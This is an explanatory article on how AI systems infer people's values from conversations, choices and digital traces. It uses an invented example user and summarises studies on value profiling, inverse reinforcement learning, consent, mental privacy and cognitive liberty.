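# Consent and mental privacy when AI systems infer people's values

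## The basic ideas of values, inference, consent and mental privacy

AI systems that talk with people, recommend things to them or record signals from their bodies can infer what those people value. Values are lasting priorities, such as security, achievement or care for others, that guide a person's choices across situations. Developers can use these inferences to fit a system's behavior to each user, who may never learn that the system has made them. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether this requires the user's consent, what valid consent would look like, and whether existing rights to privacy and freedom of thought cover the matter.

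In an invented case, Ruth, a 34-year-old accountant, starts using a chatbot in January for advice on two job offers. A trading firm in another city would double her salary, while a small company near her home that restores wetlands would pay slightly less than she earns now. In February her father has a stroke, and she asks how to split his care with a brother who lives abroad. In March she asks for a kind way to tell her parents that she will miss a religious festival the family has always kept. She lets the trading firm's deadline pass and has the chatbot draft the apology. She never says what matters most to her in life, and the chatbot never asks. Yet by May the system has a value profile of her, a record of how strongly she holds each of a set of values. The profile rates her very high on caring for her family, high on protecting nature, and low on wealth and tradition, and the chatbot's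 advice changes to fit these ratings.

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) deliberately set up a situation close to Ruth's. They had 20 people chat for about a month with a chatbot called Day, whose instructions were to act like a curious friend and didn't mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about work, friends, hobbies and worries. One participant wrote about enjoying sustainability work but having a referral for a job in quantitative finance. The job paid well, and the money could also help the environment, but the participant disliked preparing for the tests and put off applying until every place was filled. A language model then used the chats to fill in a values questionnaire for each participant, and its answers matched the participants' own moderately well.

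### Values, preferences and beliefs

Yun and colleagues distinguish values, beliefs and preferences, which people mix up in everyday speech. A value is what a person considers important, a belief is what she considers true, and a preference is what she chooses over something else. Ruth's choice of the wetlands company is a preference. Her expectation that her father will need help for at least a year is a belief. The priority she gives to caring for her family is a value, and it would keep shaping her decisions after the job offers and the illness were over.

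The same preference can come from different values. Ruth might turn down the trading firm because the move would take her away from her father, because she cares little about money, or because she wants her work to help nature. She might also turn it down because of a belief alone, such as that the firm is about to collapse. Her choice is evidence about her values but isn't enough to identify them.

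The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose model is the main one in current research, defined values in 1994 as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. Attitudes and norms, by contrast, usually concern specific actions, objects or situations (Schwartz, 2022). Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) add that each person's values have a fairly stable order of importance, and that values affect behavior through trade-offs among those relevant to a decision.

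The same article describes values as beliefs about the importance of desirable goals, which seems to conflict with a clean separation of values from beliefs. The two are consistent if the separation is between values and beliefs about how things are. A doctor could correct Ruth's expectation about her father's recovery, but no medical fact would settle how much his care matters to her.

### The Schwartz values and how the PVQ measures them

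Schwartz's original theory, published in 1992, has 10 basic values derived from three requirements of human survival: the biological needs of individuals, coordination between people, and the welfare of groups. Later research found that people reliably tell apart about 19 narrower values, so a refined version of the theory divides several of the original 10 and adds two on the borders between them.

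| Value | Goal it expresses | Narrower values in the 19-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Same |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Same |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Same |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
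| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of a culture or religion | Same |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |
| Face (refined version only) | Protection of one's public image | Face |
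| Humility (refined version only) | Recognition of one's small place in the larger scheme | Humility |

*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) arranges the values in a circle. Neighboring values are compatible, so one action can serve both. For example, a person who travels for excitement may well find it pleasurable too. Values on opposite sides conflict. Self-direction, stimulation and hedonism oppose conformity, tradition and security, while power and achievement oppose universalism and benevolence. The circle is continuous, like a color wheel, and researchers can divide it into 10 or 19 values, depending on how much detail a study needs.

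Psychologists measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Its current form, the PVQ-RR, has 57 items, three for each of the 19 values, and most people finish it in under eight minutes. Each item is a sentence about somebody else, such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which measures conformity. Respondents rate how similar that person is to them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Four of the six answers express some degree of similarity. People tend to think it socially desirable to treat values as important, so most answers fall on that side of the scale, where finer steps are needed.

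The items never use the word "value". According to Schwartz, people who have never put their values into words can still recognize them in a description of another person. The items also don't mention a setting, such as work or family, because values are supposed to hold across settings. Researchers who want to know what someone prioritizes at work can change the instructions.

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so raw scores mislead. Researchers therefore center each score on the person's own average:

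*centered score = mean of the value's three ratings − mean of all 57 ratings*

Suppose Ruth rates the three items for benevolence-caring 6, 5 and 6, and her ratings over the whole questionnaire average 4.3. Her raw score for caring is 5.67, and subtracting her overall average gives a centered score of +1.37. Someone with the same raw score but an overall average of 5.2 would get +0.47, because caring stands out less from that person's other priorities. Since every value has three items, a person's 19 centered scores always add up to zero. Ruth's centered scores show which values she puts ahead of others, but not whether she holds her values more intensely than other people hold theirs.

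Some orderings of values are also very common. Schwartz and Cieciuch analyzed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The middle-ranking group's average centered score was about +0.79 for benevolence-caring and −1.40 for power through dominance over people. A profile that puts Ruth high on caring and low on dominance would therefore describe many people, and most of what is particular to her is how far she departs from the usual pattern.

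The questionnaire measures some values more reliably than others. If three items measure the same value, people who rate one high should tend to rate the others high too. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently they do so, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. It averaged 0.70 across the 19 values but fell to 0.58 for personal security and 0.47 for humility. Yun and colleagues judge an AI's profile of participants by comparing it with their PVQ answers, which are a less reliable baseline for those two values.

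### Memory and inference

A PVQ profile comes from answers a person chose to give to questions about herself. The chatbot builds its profile of Ruth in two steps, from messages she wrote for other reasons. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) calls these steps memory and inference. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Memory consists of facts that the system extracts from what a user wrote and keeps for later use, either word for word or paraphrased. Inference is drawing conclusions about the user that her messages do not directly state.

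In their example, Alice asks a chatbot to help her write a short email requesting sick leave. She has told it nothing about her position at work, how she gets on with her manager or what is wrong with her, but a model can plausibly infer something about all three. The email contains little information about any of them, so the model relies on general knowledge of workplaces and of how people write to their bosses. In a similar example, a user who is home with a fever mentions that she can still send a client some documents that night, and the system concludes, with 78% confidence, that she may feel work pressure while sick.

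In Ruth's case, "has an offer from a trading firm" and "father had a stroke in February" are memories, while "puts family before income" is an inference. Ruth supplied the memories, so she would recognize all of them if the system recorded them correctly. An inference could surprise her, and it could be wrong even if every fact it is based on is right.

Commercial products blur this distinction. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that ChatGPT has two memory settings. One covers details that the user has explicitly asked it to remember, and the other lets it draw on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, introduced in April 2025 and much extended in 2026, that combines material from many conversations into a picture of the user without the user asking for it. Users can read a summary of this picture and correct it.

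Even before the 2026 version, ChatGPT saved most memories without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers and found that users had explicitly requested only 84 of them, or 4%. They identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently. But *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share of explicit requests, 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates.

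But saving something unasked is different from inferring it. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries rested directly on what the user had said, which suggests that most were memories in the strict sense, though the user had not asked for them. Of all the entries, 52% held psychological information. One recorded a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. Such an entry could be a memory or an inference, depending on whether the user had put it that way. It is also unclear how many entries recorded a value, because the study groups values with a person's beliefs about reality.

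### Why AI designers want to know people's values

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people intend and value. Designers need to know about values because instructions leave some choices unspecified. When Ruth asks which job is better, she does not say how much salary should count against living near her father, but a useful answer has to give each some weight. Because people disagree about such weights, the philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Yun and colleagues cite, describes the task as finding fair principles that people with differing moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Personalized alignment instead adapts the system to the individual user, so a developer needs to know something about each user's values or preferences.

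### Consent and autonomy

Valid consent is permission that meets four conditions:

- It is informed. Ruth understands what kind of conclusions the system will draw about her, what they are for and who will have them.
- It is voluntary. She can refuse without coming under pressure or losing something she cannot reasonably do without.
- It is specific. Letting the chatbot remember her father's stroke does not permit it to build a profile of her values, and permitting a profile for the sake of better advice does not permit the company to pass it to a recruiter.
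- It is revocable. She can change her mind later, and the company then has to stop using the profile.

Permission that fails any one of these is not valid consent, even if Ruth clicked "I agree".

Consent matters largely because of autonomy, which *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* (Register, Khan and colleagues, 2025) defines as control over important aspects of one's own life. Autonomy is broader than consent. People exercise it when they give or refuse consent, but also when they choose a job, decide how to care for a parent, or decide how much of themselves to show to different people.

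### Privacy, mental privacy and cognitive liberty

The limited-access view is one of three main ways philosophers have understood the privacy of personal information. On this view, a person has privacy to the extent that others do not acquire information about her, whether by watching, recording or inferring. Register and colleagues distinguish weak access, in which a person or machine merely acquires the information, from strong access, in which another subject perceives or understands it. A server that stores a profile of Ruth has weak access, while an employee who reads the profile has strong access. Whether an AI system could have strong access by itself is an open philosophical question.

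On the control view, privacy is a person's power over who gets information about her and what they do with it. A person can lose privacy on one of the two accounts and keep it on the other. If Ruth tells a friend everything about her family, the friend gains access, but Ruth has kept control. If the company holds a profile of her that it could sell at any time but never does, outsiders have gained no access, but she lacks control over whether they will.

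According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. Five things describe any flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the rule under which it passes. A doctor who tells a stranger about a patient's illness breaks confidentiality, but telling a consulting specialist might not. A flow that departs from existing norms can still be acceptable, depending on how it serves the purposes of the setting, such as patients' health in medicine, along with individual interests and wider social ends. Applying the theory to Ruth requires working out the norms of a conversation with a chatbot, which are far less settled than those of a doctor's office.

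Mental privacy is protection against others learning a person's thoughts, feelings or values without permission. Some definitions cover only neural data, which comes from measuring nervous system activity, while others cover mental information however someone obtains it. Ruth's case falls only under the broader definitions, because no device ever recorded her brain. The choice of definition also affects the scope of neurorights, which are proposed human rights to protect the brain and mind from misuse of technology.

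Cognitive liberty is a person's freedom to govern her own mind, including the freedom to use or refuse technologies that read or alter it. It overlaps with mental privacy, but either can be violated without the other. If a company secretly compiled Ruth's profile and never acted on it, it would intrude on her mental privacy without changing how she thought. A chatbot that wore down her confidence in her own judgment could interfere with her cognitive liberty without learning anything about her. International law already recognizes freedom of thought, the older right to hold thoughts and beliefs without interference. That right is absolute, meaning that a state may not restrict it even for a pressing public interest.

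## Inferring values from choices and digital traces

A system can infer what someone values from her choices, without asking her. In the 1940s the economist Paul Samuelson developed revealed preference theory, which derives people's preferences from their choices, assuming they choose rationally. By this reasoning, Ruth prefers the wetlands company to the trading firm, because she could have had either job and she let the firm's deadline pass.

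### From choices to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same reasoning to a whole course of behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns to maximize a numerical reward that its designers have specified, while in inverse reinforcement learning the reward is unknown and must be inferred from behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which reward functions would make an observed way of acting the best one available. Usually many would, including a reward of zero in every situation, which fits any behavior because no action is then better or worse than another. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

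People don't always pick the best option, so later methods assume only that they are roughly rational. On the most common assumption, better options are more likely but never certain:

*probability of a choice = exp(β × its utility) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all options*

Utility is how good an option is by the person's own priorities, and β is how reliably her choices follow those priorities. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combined observed actions with prior knowledge to give each candidate reward function a probability, rather than producing a single best guess.

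Suppose that the wetlands job would also leave Ruth more free time, and that a system considers only two hypotheses about her, "money first" and "time first". The trading job has a utility of 2 and the wetlands job a utility of 1 under "money first", and these values are reversed under "time first". The system starts with even odds and sets β to 1. If Ruth puts time first, the probability that she takes the wetlands job is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If she puts money first, it is about 27%. Once she takes the job, the odds on "time first" rise to about 2.7:1, or 73%. Two more choices of the same kind, such as declining a promotion with longer hours and then an offer from a bank, bring the odds to about 20:1, or 95%.

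The system got the 95% figure by comparing only the two hypotheses. If Ruth took the wetlands job for some other reason, such as staying near her father, the system would still give 95% for "time first".

### Telling values from mistakes

The result also depends on β. At β = 0 a person picks at random, so her choices give no information about her priorities. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the option that is worse by her own priorities. A familiar mild case is a person who wants to be home for dinner but stays late at the office every night out of habit, though the same pattern would be odd in a choice between job offers. The table shows the probability of "time first" after Ruth chooses the job with more free time.

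| Choices observed | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Three | 95% | 50% | 5% |

With β = −1, the same three choices make it 95% probable that Ruth puts money first and keeps acting against her own priorities. Observing more choices can't distinguish the two explanations, because "time first" with β = 1 and "money first" with β = −1 give the same probability to everything she could do. If the system initially assigns a 10% probability to β = −1, the probability it assigns to "time first" can never pass 90%, however many well-paid jobs she turns down.

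Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process, biases included, that turns her goals into behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behavior. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

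Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists do when they face this problem, fails here. Reversing both the goals and the planner takes very little extra description, so "wants X and pursues it" and "wants the opposite of X and always errs" are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by reflex, or that she values exactly whatever she does and so never makes a mistake. A realistic account would have to describe her biases in detail, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account must be more complex than the absurd ones, and they support this with informal arguments.

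People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions cannot be learned by observing behavior, but engineers can build them into a system. For example, a method by Owain Evans and colleagues, which Armstrong and Mindermann cite, estimates people's preferences together with specific biases such as short-sighted planning, but someone must first decide that short-sightedness is a bias rather than a preference for immediate rewards.

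If no one asks Ruth which of her choices were mistakes, the people who build the system decide for her. She let the trading firm's deadline pass within weeks of her father's stroke. She may have decided against the job, or she may have been too exhausted to reply and regretted it afterwards. Armstrong and Mindermann criticise revealed preference on the same grounds, arguing that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that a person wanted to fail. Asking Ruth would still require assumptions, since what people say about their values shifts with things as trivial as the order of the questions, but it would let her identify the choices she regards as mistakes.

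### Whether the person knows about the observation

In standard inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes a person who acts as though alone and need not know she is being watched. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an approach to AI alignment in which a human and a robot play a game. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. Each sees what the other does, so the human has a reason to teach the robot about the reward.

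In their example, a person makes two office supplies in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot that began with no idea of her preferences would conclude that a paperclip is worth between 0.5 and 1 to her, estimate 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 but shows that she is nearly indifferent between the two. The robot then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

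She has a reason to do this only if she knows the robot is learning from her, so the cooperative version assumes that she knows. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) dropped the requirement that the human be fully rational and solved larger versions of the game. In its solutions too, the human teaches and the robot treats her actions as teaching. Such a robot would misread a person who didn't know it was learning from her, taking her two paperclips as a deliberate signal of a strong preference when she was only following a slight one.

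Awareness is still less than consent, and the game as defined gives the human no way to decline to play. The model also excludes observers with other interests, such as advertisers, because it defines the robot's reward as the human's own.

### Facebook likes and other traces

Most profiling relies on correlation and doesn't try to reconstruct people's reasons. Researchers collect behavioral records from people who have also filled in a questionnaire, find patterns that go with particular answers, and use those patterns to infer other people's answers. This avoids having to separate values from mistakes, but only by assuming the questionnaire answers are true.

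The best-known study of this kind is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013). They studied 58,466 American volunteers with an average of 170 Facebook likes each. They arranged the data as a grid of users against 55,814 likes, compressed it to 100 dimensions that summarized which likes tend to go together, and used regression to predict each trait. Given one Democrat and one Republican at random, the model could tell which was which 85% of the time. For a Christian and a Muslim, the figure was 82%. Guessing would score 50% on both tests. These percentages are not the shares of users the model would label correctly, which can be high even without any ability to predict the trait. About 90% of the users in the religion sample were Christian, so calling everyone a Christian would label 90% of them correctly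 without distinguishing Christians from Muslims.

Many of the likes that helped predict a trait had no obvious link to it. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, and fewer than 5% of the users labeled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages. Avoiding revealing content therefore gave users little protection. Kosinski and colleagues warned that companies, governments or even Facebook friends could run such predictions on large numbers of people without their consent and without their noticing.

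Party and religion are at best indirect evidence of values. Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, tried to predict values themselves. They recruited 7,633 people who closely matched the US population, had them complete questionnaires that included the Schwartz values, and with their permission recorded a month of web browsing or smartphone use. Models predicted demographic traits well from these records but values much less well, and the paper describes the results as "still far from unveiling individuals' psychological fabric". An earlier attempt to predict Schwartz values from Facebook likes had also performed poorly. Kalimeri and colleagues expected moral traits to show more clearly in what people write than in which pages they visit.

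Large language models can use people's nonpolitical writing to infer their politics, without being trained for the task. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classify writers as Democrats or Republicans from posts on topics other than politics. They measured its performance with F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses; guessing would score about 0.5. On Reddit, the model scored 0.61 when it judged one text at a time. When the researchers pooled each user's texts and kept only the judgments in which the model was most confident, the score rose to 0.80, close to the 0.83 it reached on openly political posts. On Debate.org, an argument site, the pooled score was 0.69. The clues included mentions of Taylor Swift or Tesla. Ordinary users may be harder to classify, because the Reddit sample included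 only people whose comments had won approval in partisan forums. However, current models are several generations newer and may do better.

Even people who post nothing leave traces, including the advertisements they are shown. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025), 891 Australian volunteers installed a browser plugin that recorded 435,314 Facebook advertisements shown to them. From the ads alone, a Google model picked the right party preference out of five categories for about 42% of users, against 20% for random draws based on national statistics. The model was much weaker on the less common answers. With every category weighted equally, its F1 score was 26%, compared with 16% for the random draws. Its predictions are too inaccurate to rely on for any one person, but they could still shift the average result when someone targets a large group. Chen and colleagues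 point out that an ordinary browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could collect the same data unnoticed.

Some researchers now build value profiles from large collections of digital traces. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes a model that its developers used to detect Schwartz values in 11.4 million comments by 19,000 Reddit users. These profiles capture the values people express in comments, but someone who defends tradition in an argument may not live by it.

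*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a paper on inferring young people's mental health from their conversations, distinguishes three tests that apply equally well to inferring values. Predictions should match what people report about themselves, preserve the real differences between people, and rest on evidence that can support them. A system that gave everyone the same average profile could do fairly well on the first test, because people rank values so similarly, but it would fail the second because it would reveal nothing about any individual.

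### General User Models

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws on nearly everything a person does on a computer. It takes screenshots as she works, and one AI model turns them into written descriptions. Another proposes statements about her, each with a reason and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The system then retrieves related statements and revises them, raising or lowering its confidence in them as evidence accumulates. Each statement also has a decay rate, because "is a PhD student" stays true for longer than "is fixing a bug".

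Some of the statements concern values. From emails about food deliveries, the system inferred that one participant valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. From screenshots, it inferred that another prioritized communicating with an academic advisor over other people. The second participant agreed, but was preparing for a qualifying exam at the time, so the five days of screenshots may reflect a busy week rather than a lasting priority.

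In a test on 18 people's last 200 emails, participants rated 76% of the statements accurate, including all of those with the highest confidence. In a five-day test using five people's screens, participants rated 79% accurate. Both figures include plain facts, such as where someone works, as well as judgments about priorities. The confidence ratings were less reliable in the screen test, with a Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.28, compared with 0.17 for email. Giving every statement 50% confidence would score 0.25. Shaikh and colleagues attribute the error mainly to excessive caution, which they consider safer than overconfidence.

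The system also has to infer what it is allowed to observe. An audit step based on the theory of contextual integrity uses information the system already has about a person's habits to block anything she wouldn't expect it to record. In the email test, participants flagged 7 of 180 statements as privacy violations, some because the statements named friends who had never agreed to take part. In the screen test, the audit let sensitive topics through because one participant had discussed them with other people, but that participant wanted stricter rules than this past behavior implied.

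*Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a more recent desktop assistant of this type, in which a language model condenses detailed notes on a user's behavior into a short summary of her underlying intentions and preferences. The developers instruct the model, in plain English, not to treat a recurring application or task as a preference. This instruction is a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

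All five participants in Shaikh and colleagues' study had agreed to be observed, but two sometimes forgot about it. One worried at first about what to say but stopped caring after a day. The researchers recommend running such models only on the user's own computer or on infrastructure the user controls. They also warn that companies could build these models from users' activity in the companies' own applications, without the users' consent.

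## Inferring values from conversations

Conversations often include people's own reasons for what they do, which likes and browsing records lack. Several values could explain Ruth's choice of the wetlands job, but if she tells the chatbot that she couldn't bear to live far from her father, some of those explanations become much less likely. Language models can detect such remarks without special training, and researchers have used the models to turn whole chat histories into value profiles.

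### From messages to a profile

*Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes a web application that builds value profiles from people's chats with friends, relatives and colleagues. It first splits each chat log into conversations wherever more than two hours pass between messages. In pilot tests, cutoffs under one hour often broke continuous exchanges into pieces too short to interpret, while cutoffs over four hours merged conversations on different subjects.

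A language model then labels each conversation for the ten basic Schwartz values. It receives both sides of the exchange but rates only the user. For each value, it writes a one-sentence analysis and gives a rating from 1 (the user expresses the opposite of the value) to 5 (the user expresses it strongly). If the conversation has no evidence either way, the model is supposed to answer "No data". It also scores, from 0 to 100, how much the conversation as a whole reveals about the user's values (insightfulness) and how clearly it shows one particular value (confidence).

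These scores determine how much each rating counts:

*weight = (0.2 + 0.8 × insightfulness ÷ 100) × (confidence ÷ 100)*

The final rating for a value is a weighted average over all conversations with evidence about it. At equal confidence, the most insightful conversation possible counts five times as much as the least insightful. Koo and colleagues chose this ratio because pilot participants found that the resulting profiles fit their relationships better.

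Suppose the application rated Ruth's benevolence from three of her conversations:

| Conversation | Rating | Insightfulness | Confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing her father's care with her brother | 5 | 90 | 95 | 0.87 |
| Declining a colleague's birthday lunch | 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.14 |
| Fixing a spreadsheet formula | No data | 5 | None | None |

The weighted average is 4.7, while a plain average of the two ratings would be 4. The conversation about her father gets most of the weight because it gives far more evidence of how much she cares for others.

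Yun and colleagues used a more direct method in their study of the chatbot Day. They gave each participant's chat history to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and had it answer all 57 PVQ items as if it were that participant, with a score, a confidence level and supporting evidence for each. This makes it easy to compare the model's answers with the participant's own. But the model has to score every item, even if the participant never mentioned anything related to it.

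### How well a month of chat predicts a questionnaire

The 20 participants were 23 years old on average and came from the researchers' personal and professional networks. They chatted with Day for 3.3 hours on average, over at least six sessions. Day's main instructions didn't mention values, but a second model was asked about the person's "core motivations, fears, values" in one version of its prompt. Before each session, this second model read the participant's earlier messages and wrote a strategy for Day.

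The model's value scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own. (A rank correlation compares two orderings and equals 1 if they are identical.) Yun and colleagues computed it from scores for the 19 values rather than answers to single items. They call it "aggregated" but don't specify whether they pooled all the participants' scores, averaged them first, or calculated a correlation for each person. With any of these methods, a model could again do fairly well by giving everyone the same typical profile.

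Averaged over the 19 values, 30.1% of the model's answers matched the participant's exactly on the six-point scale and 63.6% came within one point, while the remaining 36.4% were off by two points or more. Random guessing would do worse, matching exactly about 17% of the time and coming within one point at most half the time.

Yun and colleagues also report weighted kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance given how often people choose each answer. It is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Its average over the 19 values is only about 0.25, with the highest scores for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). It was lowest for independent thought (0.01), even though 75% of the model's answers about that value came within one point. A model can come close every time without telling people apart if nearly everyone rates a value high.

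Research on personality also gives reason for caution, although personality concerns how people tend to behave rather than what they consider important. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three models on 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the models' inferences with questionnaires from the same sessions and concluded that the models' ability to infer personality was still limited.

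Gemini tended to overestimate how much the 20 participants valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from the model's training data. If Ruth's chatbot has the same bias, her low rating for tradition may reflect it as well as the festival she missed. Gemini also cited one participant's lunch of "cheap but good kebab" as evidence that wealth mattered little to him, although he had rated wealth 5 out of 6.

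When participants compared two unlabeled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own survey answers. The other five preferred the model's chart. One realized she had misread some of the questions, and another thought Koreans like herself tended to choose answers in the middle. The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard, and its flaws may explain some of the disagreements between the charts.

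By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but 17 worried about companies using the technology. Yun and colleagues share this worry and warn of "weaponized empathy", responses that sound caring and understanding but are optimized to steer people's behavior and extract information from them. They argue that the motives people have for influencing each other, such as status, affection or money, are easier to recognize than objectives set during a model's training. Day had no hidden objective, and the study didn't test whether value profiles make a chatbot more persuasive.

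### Silence and convincing explanations

One participant had rated the stability and security of his country 5 out of 6. The model rated it 2 and wrote, in his voice, that it was "not really something I think about". The subject had never come up in his chats with Day, and the model treated its absence as evidence that he didn't hold the value.

The "No data" option in Value Faces addresses this error. Koo and colleagues found in pilot tests that, without it, models gave low ratings to values people hadn't discussed. Suppose the model had rated Ruth's benevolence 1 in the spreadsheet conversation, with a confidence of 80. Her average would fall from 4.7 to 4.1. Ten such conversations would bring it down to 2.3, on the side of the scale for people who express the opposite of benevolence, even though she had only asked for help with spreadsheets.

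A model can sometimes correctly infer a value that a person never discusses directly, if the conversation contains indirect evidence of it. For one participant, the model rated national security 5 out of 6, matching his own answer, based on his interest in strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school.

When the participant with the rating of 2 read the model's reasoning, he responded, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues interpret this as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, and think the fluent explanation led him to doubt a value he held. The explanation may instead have helped him notice something about himself. Another participant, who had rated caring for nature 5 and received a 2, decided the lower score was fair in one respect, because she cared about nature but did little to protect it.

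The study can't show which interpretation is right in his case, because its only measure of his values is what he says about them, which the explanation may have changed. His agreement afterwards is therefore weak evidence that the model was accurate. Answers people give before seeing a model's output are a better test of its accuracy.

Even when a system detects that evidence is missing, it may fill the gap with assumptions about which traits go together. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave models the answers of 816 people in China to a 20-item personality test and asked the models to predict those people's answers on nine other psychological scales. The models largely reproduced the pattern of correlations between traits but made the correlations too strong. Gemini 2.5's were about 1.4 times as strong as those in the human data.

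The models that exaggerated most also predicted individuals' scores best, but exaggeration makes people look more consistent than they are. If models also exaggerate when they infer values, a system that knows only that Ruth cares for her family might be too sure that she cares little about power. Someone who cares strongly about both would then be especially likely to get a false profile.

All of these studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may interpret the same chats better, but they can't find direct evidence of a value in a conversation that has none.

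### Different profiles for different relationships

Value Faces produces a separate profile for each chat partner or group. Koo and colleagues tested it with 18 people, who uploaded 79 chat logs from iMessage, WhatsApp, Discord and Slack. Their median age was 19.5, and all had attended or were attending college.

Since the logs were private, the researchers limited what they collected and kept:

- The participant's own browser processed the exported file. The server received only message text, times and pseudonyms, after the participant had checked a preview and confirmed the upload.
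- The software replaced the authors' names with generic labels before the model received the text.
- The model, Google's freely downloadable Gemma 3, ran on infrastructure that the university managed, so no message text went to a commercial AI service.
- After labeling, the researchers deleted the messages and kept only de-identified numbers.

Several people in pilot sessions held back conversations they considered too sensitive. The profiles may therefore leave out some of the relationships in which people express their values most strongly.

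The researchers tested whether the profiles really differed between relationships by building them from 70% of the conversations and matching some of the rest to the most similar profile. They matched 36.8% to the right relationship, compared with 23.0% by chance, and did better than chance for 16 of the 18 participants. This showed that the profiles did differ, although a single conversation was weak evidence of which relationship it came from.

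Before seeing their results, participants also answered questions about these differences, such as whether they showed more achievement toward one person than another. Leaving out neutral answers, they agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71.2% of the time. The questions covered only the largest of the statistically significant differences that the system found for each person, so its accuracy on subtler differences is unknown. The researchers didn't have outsiders check the model's labels, because that would have meant showing them private conversations.

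Some differences came from people's roles. One participant showed more power and less benevolence in a group project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. Other differences came from missing context. The model treated a joke between a participant and his mother as serious, and it had no way of detecting that another participant called his father whenever he had something important to discuss.

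Koo and colleagues call the values a person expresses in a particular relationship "demonstrated values", and they don't treat any one profile as more authentic than the others. This can fit with Schwartz's definition of values as goals that apply across situations. In his theory, values influence action when a situation makes them relevant, so a person with stable priorities could express different ones to her boss and her mother. One participant, for example, said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested.

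The study therefore shows that chats from one relationship are a biased sample of a person's priorities, but it doesn't rule out that people have a general order of priorities. Combining all of a person's chats wouldn't remove the bias, because the result would depend on whom she texts most and would miss the people she mainly talks to in person. The profile of Ruth has the same limitation. She mostly asks her chatbot for help with a difficult decision and a sick father, and her colleagues or old friends might see quite different priorities.

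### What redaction leaves behind

Organizations that store or share chat logs often remove names and other identifying details, assuming that the rest is safe to pass on. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues cast doubt on this assumption by showing that language models could infer personal attributes from ordinary text, including public Reddit profiles. Yun and colleagues describe those inferences as close to human labelers' in accuracy, at a fraction of the cost.

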